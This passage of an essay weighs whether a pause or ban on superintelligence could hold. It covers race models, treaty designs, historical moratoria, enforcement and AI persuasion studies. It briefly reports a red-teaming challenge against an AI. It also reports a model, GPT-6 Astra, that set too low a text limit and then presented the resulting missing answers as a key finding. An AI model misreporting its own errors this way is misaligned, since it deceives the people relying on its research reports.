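If C is below the first number, both states race. If it is above the second, both pause. In between, they are in a stag hunt, where each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause. Pausing is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller, because the loser has less to fear. Uncertainty also helps, because cutting corners no longer makes a win nearly certain.

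When one state has a large lead, the trailing state has more reason to keep racing. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The leader should pause whatever its rival does once C reaches about 1, but the trailing state should keep racing until C reaches 3.7, hoping to overtake. If the loser were guaranteed half of what the winner gets, the trailing state's threshold would fall to 1.3. This is a further reason for the United States and China to agree on how to share the benefits before either has won.

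The model is less useful for analysing a permanent refusal, because one state eventually wins even when both pause. It also assumes that a pause removes all the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments see losing control as increasingly costly, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This is weak evidence that a moratorium is getting closer, because C measures the cost of losing control relative to the benefit of winning, and governments may have come to value winning more as well.

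### How long a limit could last

Governments that want to hold back still have to catch cheats. Advanced AI chips come from a handful of companies and large data centers are hard to hide, but better training methods are much easier to keep secret. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up.

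The convention banning biological weapons had no effective means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program for years despite the ban. Research on algorithms needs even less equipment that an inspector could find. Carlsmith guesses a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer, but he doubts a pause could last for decades.

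That is enough for some purposes. In the first section's example, where building was permanent and people heeded the evidence half the time, waiting was worthwhile only if s was at least 0.83. If a limit has a 5% chance of failing each year, s stays above that level for about three and a half years. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable for safety research. But three and a half years would be very little time for a long reflection.

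### Which AI would count as a tool

The leading models are already general and highly skilled, and METR found that they can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That puts them near, and perhaps inside, the area where Aguirre's three circles overlap. A tools-only period that began now would therefore mean withdrawing or restricting AI that people already use.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a detailed draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization behind Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign for a ban. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1 used four times the upper limit and gpt-oss-120B used five times, and anyone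 can download both models. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, including the most capable, but would prohibit new training runs well below the scale of those models.

This was a sensible compromise in 2025, but it may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues write that if an AI can substantially automate AI research, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train it, because it could discover methods that make up for a shortage of chips. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a committee of the British Parliament, White (2026) writes that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR that AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research.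 Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that OpenAI valued the work its research agents did in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, a treaty signed now would probably need the more invasive controls they had hoped to avoid.

Those controls would be awkward to design because the same model can be a tool or an agent. When it answers one question at a time, a person decides what happens next, but it can work unattended for a day if someone connects it to software that feeds its answers back to it and lets it run programs. Governments could limit how long a model runs without human approval, or bar it from AI research. Companies could apply such rules to models on their own servers, but the rules would be hard to enforce on copies people have already downloaded.

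Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI would also keep improving under a fixed cap on computation, because data and algorithms still get better. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into general AI too, while allowing narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

Some tools would also speed up progress toward superintelligence. A system that reads medical scans would contribute very little, but one that writes software or designs chips could help a secret AI project as much as an honest business. Tools for deliberation are a difficult case because an AI that can weigh arguments on any subject is far more useful than one that only predicts how proteins fold, but is also much closer to general AI. Carlsmith suspects that giving up the most dangerous systems will mean sacrificing more than Aguirre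 hopes. He also doubts that tool AI can be a permanent arrangement, and sees it as a stage on the way to something else.

### Who could lift the restriction

The choice also disappears if nobody can end the tools-only period. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition that would end only when scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition could last indefinitely if the public kept refusing. The passage that Roussel and colleagues quote doesn't specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met, so a government eager to build could announce that scientists now agreed.

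MIRI's treaty is clearer about who decides. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would have to approve any fundamental change unanimously, and the members would review the treaty every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious global project to build it. Either government could keep the ban forever by vetoing the change.

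Countries would also find it hard to leave the treaty. Article XV of the full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives it unlimited duration. A country that withdraws must give a year's notice and remove its large clusters of AI chips during that year, so that it cannot build superintelligence afterward. The United States or China might refuse to remove them, and the other members would then have to decide whether to use force.

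Finke proposes a five-year treaty, during which a new organization would work out what would make further development safe. If governments could not agree on the organization's conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A country could also leave at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Under this plan, a government that wants to build needs only to refuse an extension, whereas under MIRI's plan it needs its rival's consent. When governments disagree, a treaty either continues, which protects the option of never building, or lapses, which protects the option of building later, so no voting rule fully protects both.

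Britain's proposed Manchester Compact does not yet include a ban, so it has no terms for lifting one. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain wants countries to agree on four guardrails during its G20 presidency next year. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. The government's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A superintelligence that people could reliably control might satisfy all four guardrails, so the compact would raise r, the chance of undoing a mistake, more than it would raise s.

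Britain intends to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead the effort but needs the United States and China to join.

### What evidence would be enough

Whoever decides whether to build superintelligence will need evidence that it would be safe. According to Faisal, the AI Security Institute's leaders told the prime minister in November that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. So the scientific condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* is far from being met.

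A precise test would be easier to judge than a consensus, but it might measure the wrong thing. Finke describes a study in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the researchers opened the challenge to anyone, several people did within five days. Companies that want to build superintelligence would also work hard to pass whatever test a treaty specified, whether or not passing it made their AI safe.

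Carlsmith criticizes people who would insist on near certainty, something like a formal proof, because other dangers continue while everyone waits. He roughly puts an individual's risk of death at 0.75% a year and other existential risks at 0.1% a year, and from these figures estimates that further delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year. He thinks this is easy to achieve for years, though maybe not for decades.

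The evidence might also be secret, since a company may have to reveal how its next system works to show that it is safe. Within one country, the company could show this evidence to a regulator that has no AI project of its own. But an international body would employ people from rival countries, and Carlsmith expects each government to assume that its secrets would leak. Leaked methods would help any secret projects, which would shorten how long the treaty could hold.

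Governments have already met a milder version of this problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, refused for the same reason the company had given for the redactions, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. If a company will not readily show such evidence to the parliament of a friendly country, it is hard to see how American and Chinese inspectors would agree to exchange it.

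### Could the answer be "never"?

Carlsmith thinks deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake. More importantly, he expects humanity won't have that option, because no restriction will hold well enough. A ban with a 2% chance of failing each year has about an even chance of lasting 34 years. If he is right, supporters of the tools-first order would be deciding when to build superintelligence, or when to let someone else build it, rather than whether it gets built.

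But the chance of failure probably depends on what people learn. Suppose that deliberation and research convince governments that superintelligence would be a catastrophe for everyone. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, this raises C, and if C rises far enough, each state prefers to hold back even if its rival doesn't. A ban would then be easier to maintain than the pause that came before it. "Never" is therefore most realistic when the evidence against superintelligence is strong and widely accepted, which is also when people would most want it. It is much less realistic if superintelligence would be bad for most people but good for the few who controlled it, because they would still want to build it.

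### How earlier restrictions ended

Biologists once ended a moratorium by deciding that they could work safely. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume under safety measures matched to the danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976 and later relaxed them. The pause was short and ended in a real decision, but most of the people who made it were scientists who wanted to resume their work. They also had well-understood laboratory methods for containing dangerous microbes, and nobody has an equivalent for superintelligence.

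The restriction on heritable human genome editing, which changes genes that children pass on, has lasted longer. In 2015, the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. These conditions closely resemble those in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, and in 2023 the organizers of another summit said the practice was still unacceptable. The restriction survived He's violation because the rest of the world could still refuse to follow him, whereas a single violation of a ban on superintelligence might take that choice away from everyone.

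Arms treaties are the closest comparison for rival states. Finke examined treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for deciding that it had achieved its purpose and should end. Their exit provisions mainly cover countries that want to leave early. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and their guns, including ships not yet designed. It lasted about 14 years. Several countries violated it, at least in spirit, and Japan then gave notice to end it. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on missile defenses had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2002, saying the treaty prevented it from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states.

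These cases suggest that rivals can limit a military technology for a decade or more, which is somewhat better than Carlsmith's guess for AI. But both arms treaties ended because one country decided that the limits no longer suited it, not because the parties had jointly concluded that it was safe to stop. If a treaty on superintelligence ended in the same way, deliberation would have had little influence on the result.

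### The power to enforce

Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that enforcing it would concentrate power. This need not happen within a country, since a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe planes without building planes itself. But there is no neutral regulator between countries, so the power to approve AI would tend to go to whoever already has the most powerful AI, such as a joint international project or a dominant military power. Monitoring algorithmic research would also require watching researchers, and he finds data center inspections much less scary than the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody is cheating.

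Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse. They expect that without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence and one to ten people will control it. Chip inspections are less frightening than that. But Carlsmith notes that the distribution of power could get worse during a pause, whereas safety research is unlikely to go backward. A government could use the years of a ban to improve its surveillance, and the leaders who enforced the ban on everyone else would then be in the best position to break it.

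So better enforcement can raise s and still make waiting worse. Suppose secret projects have a 5% chance of ending a ban each year. Watching researchers closely reduces this to 1%, but adds a 2% yearly chance that the watchers seize power. After ten years, the choice has a 74% chance of having survived, instead of 60%. Under the first section's formula, a surviving choice is worth 40 and the wait itself subtracts 10, assuming building is permanent and people heed the evidence half the time. Suppose also that a secret project is worth −20 and a seizure of power is worth −100. The value of waiting then falls from 0.60 × 40 − 0.40 × 20 − 10 = 6 to 0.74 × 40 − 0.09 × 20 − 0.175 × 100 − 10, which is about 0. With these invented numbers, surveillance that reduced the danger from secret projects by the same amount would make waiting better if it added less than about a 1.5% yearly chance of a seizure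 of power.

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, making their work transparent and giving their powers an expiry date. The expiry date would have the same drawback here as in MacAskill's proposal, since anyone who wanted to build superintelligence could wait until it passed.

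## Would deliberation produce knowledge that people act on?

Even if a restriction holds and governments can still lift it, waiting gains little unless people change course because of what they learn. The chance that they do is q in the first section's formula. The examples so far have used the same q for every society, but according to a well-known argument, q is lowest where it matters most.

### The societies that most need to learn

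The argument comes from a debate about whether extinction is worth preventing, which some people doubt because humanity's future may not be good overall. A common answer is that extinction is permanent, whereas a surviving civilization can learn more and shut itself down later if that seems best. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* rejects this answer. If the future is going terribly, its inhabitants are probably unable or unwilling to end it, because a society that could reflect carefully and act together would not have let things get so bad. The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who think most of the expected harm lies in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI. Those agents would make a worse decision than we would now, so we gain nothing by leaving it to them. Gloor's objection to option value, described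 earlier, is similar.

Suppose we don't know whether our society is careful or careless, and the odds are even. If a careful society builds superintelligence, it goes badly 20% of the time, and the society heeds evidence 90% of the time. For a careless society, the figures are 60% and 10%. The average chance of a bad outcome is still 40%, and q, the average chance of heeding evidence, is still 0.5. But if building is permanent and the choice is sure to survive, learning is now worth 12 instead of 20, because the careless society seldom uses what it learns. Waiting loses 10, so its net advantage falls from 10 to 2.

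The objection is weaker against the tools-first order than against the original argument about extinction. In the extinction case, the people who would have to choose extinction already live in the terrible future. In the tools-first order, people decide before they have built superintelligence, so they may be no worse at deciding than we are. They also only have to keep refusing to build it, which is easier than ending a civilization.

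Building first is closer to the original case. It relies on people correcting their mistakes after advanced AI exists, when a bad outcome may already have put the wrong people in charge. The objection is therefore a reason to lower r, the chance of undoing a bad decision, as well as q. It also applies to AI advisers, since a ruler who badly needs moral advice may be the least likely to ask for it.

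One commenter replied that the essay's title is too broad, because the essay's argument is about preventing extinction and there are many other ways to keep options open. Gloor also thinks some option value remains, because even after careful reflection there would be some harm left to prevent, and our descendants might discover something that changes which risks look largest. He concludes that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so.

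Another commenter's objection is harder to answer. They argue that even a future in which humans stay in control and reflect carefully could be terrible, because people might accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous benefits, or endorse harsh retribution. The commenter thinks option value works best for a person whose own options stay open, and does not trust humanity to choose as they would. They compare humanity to a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips, but which first reflects on whether to make them green or blue. How much someone should give up to keep the choice open therefore depends on how much they expect to agree with the people who eventually make it.

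### Dai's eight flaws

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, where Dai proposes repairing human flaws before anyone builds powerful AI, he lists eight that he considers especially hard to fix. Four concern ability:

- People have no workable moral framework, since the main theories all have serious problems.
- They are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy.
- They don't realize how bad they are. Dai's examples are early MIRI and FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, which he thinks tried to have as much impact as possible while taking their own competence for granted.
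- They don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to get better at it.

The others are about motives and judgment:

- Morality is in practice a kind of status game, in which careful philosophy and strategy usually earn little respect.
- People want power and rank, which not everyone can have, and they rarely discuss this openly.
- They are easy to manipulate through flattery, infatuation, hero worship or a plausible-sounding philosophy such as Ayn Rand's Objectivism.
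- They don't see how these problems fit together, so they put too much trust in partial solutions.

Some of these flaws would make people ignore what they had learned, which lowers q. Others would make them act on a mistake, which the formula leaves out because it assumes that whatever society learns is true. Suppose society always acts on its verdict about superintelligence, and the verdict is right with probability a, whether building would turn out well or badly. If building is permanent and the choice survives, waiting is worth

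0.6a × 100 − 0.4(1 − a) × 100 − 10 = 100a − 50

Building now is worth 20, so waiting is better only if the verdict is right more than 70% of the time. At 60%, the verdict is useless even if delay does no harm. A society that overestimates the verdict's accuracy could do worse by following it than by ignoring it.

Some commenters thought Dai was too harsh. One argued that the low status of philosophy may serve a purpose, because a society that admired abstract thinking above all would get little done. The same commenter attributed FTX's collapse to fraud and bad incentives, and thought the most important flaw was poor large-scale coordination, which Dai mentions only in passing. Coordination may be the most important flaw, but that doesn't make q high. Two governments could both learn that superintelligence is dangerous and still race, because neither trusts the other to stop.

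### Ord's three thousand years

Ord is more optimistic because humanity has made moral progress for about three thousand years through a messy mixture of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion, even though often only a few scattered people had the ability and freedom to think about moral questions. He thinks humanity should succeed if people remove the traps where the process could get stuck and allow enough time.

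This record of progress is good evidence against the view that people must fix their flaws before they can learn anything, since earlier generations presumably had the same flaws. Dai himself bases his main hope on it. But the progress will continue only if its causes do, and Dai calls those causes mysterious.

One of his commenters suggested that machines made it easier to be decent and that cameras made it riskier for public figures to misbehave. He or she doubts that people themselves have changed much, because they say they oppose cruelty to animals and keep paying for it. Another commenter credits a large network of people with different blind spots who point out each other's errors, and worries that a few AI models will come to dominate it. If the first commenter is right, a long deliberation would add little unless incentives also improved, whereas the second commenter's view implies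 that it would help as long as people kept thinking for themselves.

Moral progress is also hard to measure fairly. We judge the past by today's values, so it would look worse than the present even if values had only drifted. Drift seems a poor explanation for the abolition of slavery, since abolitionists often appealed to principles their opponents already held, but other changes are less clear.

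Even if Ord is right, the process is slow, and he would ideally give it thousands of years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that q starts at 0 and moves half of the remaining distance to 1 every hundred years, while the choice has a 1% chance of disappearing each year. The product of s and q then peaks at 0.19 after about 75 years. At that point, learning is worth less than 8, which is less than the 10 that society loses by waiting.

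If the yearly risk is only 0.1%, a 300-year wait gives an s of 0.74 and a q of 0.875. With L at −20, waiting beats building now by 5 to 6 points. Moral progress is therefore a good reason to wait only if society is already very safe. Ord asks for safety first, but Carlsmith doubts that a pause on AI could last even decades.

### Whether reflection has one answer

The result of reflection may also depend on the path people take. In the discussion of Dai's post, one commenter imagines someone who plans to work out ethics by first learning a lot of facts. They must still choose whether to start with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy, and each thing they learn affects how they understand the next. Slightly different versions of the same plan could lead to fierce disagreement, which perfect memory and vast intelligence might not prevent.

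The commenter also distrusts conclusions about situations far from anyone's experience. A teenager might sincerely want to become a doctor, train for more than ten years, and hate the job within a month. A civilization that decided only happiness mattered might convert the universe into something that produces it, leaving nobody to notice the mistake.

Others questioned whether "mistake" means anything here. One replied that people construct new values in unfamiliar situations rather than discovering a finished set they already have, and that there may be several legitimate ways to construct them. Another thought that if someone reflects in a way they endorse, the values they end up with are their true values.

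The first commenter replied by comparing reflection to finding the prime factors of an enormous number. Someone could use the best available method for a hundred years and still miss a factor. A stranger who knew the missing factor could correct them, but a hypnotist could also convince them that the answer was 2 × 2. So a good method of reflection must accept helpful information and reject harmful information. The other commenter pointed out that a number's factors are the same whatever method people use, but the answers to ethical questions may depend on the method.

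The decision about superintelligence involves both factual questions and questions of value. Whether a method keeps an AI under control has one answer, so competent researchers who start in different places should eventually agree on it. There may be no single answer to whether a world with superintelligence is worth having. Two societies that know all the same facts could make opposite choices about building it, and both could be satisfied. Path dependence is therefore a much stronger objection to spending centuries learning what to value than to spending a few years learning whether alignment works.

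The commenter suggests avoiding the pursuit of any set of values to the extreme, and starting with changes that nearly everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. Dai thinks it plausible, but far from certain, that enough competent reflection could settle such questions, and he wants to find out before anyone makes irreversible choices.

### Could AI do the philosophy?

Dai fears that AI will speed up mathematics and persuasion more than philosophy. A computer can check a formal proof, and a company can easily measure whether a user changed their mind, but nobody can quickly check a theory of justice. The same fear extends to long-range strategy, which offers just as little quick feedback for training AI.

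Dai also thinks that defending people against AI manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy. He expects this to take at least several decades, judging by comparable fields such as metaethics. If so, people might have to work on philosophy for decades before they could safely use AI for it.

If Davidson is right that philosophy needs only thought, many fast AI philosophers could do a great deal of it. He accepts that AI won't speed philosophy up at all if it can't do it properly, though he thinks AI has been fairly good at it so far. Davidson and Dai could both be right, because Davidson is mainly describing what happens once AI is competent at philosophy, and Dai doubts that it will become competent in time.

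Direct tests are scarce, partly because the examiners would have to agree on the answers. METR found that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which gives Dai some support. Tests of open-ended research provide indirect evidence. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to staff. The best models met 65% of the requirements. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work requiring judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

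A month later, Epoch tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Another Epoch test asked models to invent a machine learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, according to Owen and Bye (2026) in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

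None of these tasks involved ethics, so they are weak evidence about how well AI can do moral philosophy. But an AI that mistakes its own errors for discoveries would be a poor guide in a field where no experiment can expose them. These weaknesses matter most for the tools-first order if its rules keep AI near today's level. Supporters of the build-first order can hope that later models will do better, since models are improving quickly. But they still need AI to become good at philosophy before it becomes powerful enough to make the decision irreversible.

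### Do people act on what AI tells them?

AI can change people's minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, even though the debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In another experiment, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

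The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. People in these experiments responded to arguments but were poor at filtering out false ones, which is a reason to expect that deliberation has a good chance of producing a verdict people act on and a lower chance of producing a correct one.

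Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A public that learned something important in the first year of a long pause might need regular reminders to act on it in the tenth year. The effect of misleading claims would also fade, unless somebody kept repeating them.

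Covert persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations.

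This is some reassurance about the manipulation Dai fears in everyday life. But people using AI to deliberate would be choosing to have long conversations about a disputed question, which is much closer to the condition that produced the 21 points. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) also finds no evidence that the persuasion seen in studies has appeared outside them. If study results don't carry over to everyday life, AI that explains moral arguments well in a study might also have little effect on a real political decision.

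AI advice can change people's choices as well as their opinions, but whether they choose better depends on who controls the AI. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when it was presented as a bank's, even though participants were told that the bank had an interest in their choice.

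Warnings can work better than this. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested the effect of disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade across 60 British policy issues. Disclosure reduced persuasion on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more.

But warnings can also make people less receptive to accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. A short message describing the AI as biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. Companies that wanted to build superintelligence, or campaigners who wanted to stop it, could use the same tactic against inconvenient evidence. Assuming that building is permanent and L is −20, a 28% reduction in q, from 0.75 to 0.54, would mean that waiting is better only if the choice has more than a 0.81 chance of surviving, up from 0.71.

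### Deliberating in groups

A decision about superintelligence would also require people who disagree to reach a decision together. The best-known attempt to help with this is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. One language model reads the participants' opinions and drafts group statements, and a second predicts how far each person will endorse them. Participants criticize the result and the system revises it. More than 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), and people also saw them as more impartial, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026)

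This is evidence that AI can help people find wording they agree on, which would be useful for drafting a treaty. But a group can agree on something false, so agreement isn't knowledge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* attributes to Volpe the philosophical objection that a system designed to produce consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to keep disagreeing.

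AI facilitators don't always improve discussions. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of three decided how to allocate money to charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 both without a facilitator and with either of two kinds of AI facilitator, and people felt about equally heard. These ratings don't measure whether the groups chose better charities, but they provide no evidence that the AI made people more committed to the result.

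*Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Letting AI representatives deliberate for them would save that effort, but people who hadn't followed the argument might see little reason to accept its conclusion.

Some people may not take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. An AI-run assembly on superintelligence might therefore lose many of the people most inclined to oppose building it. If the assembly then recommended building it, those people would have good reason to say that the assembly hadn't represented them.
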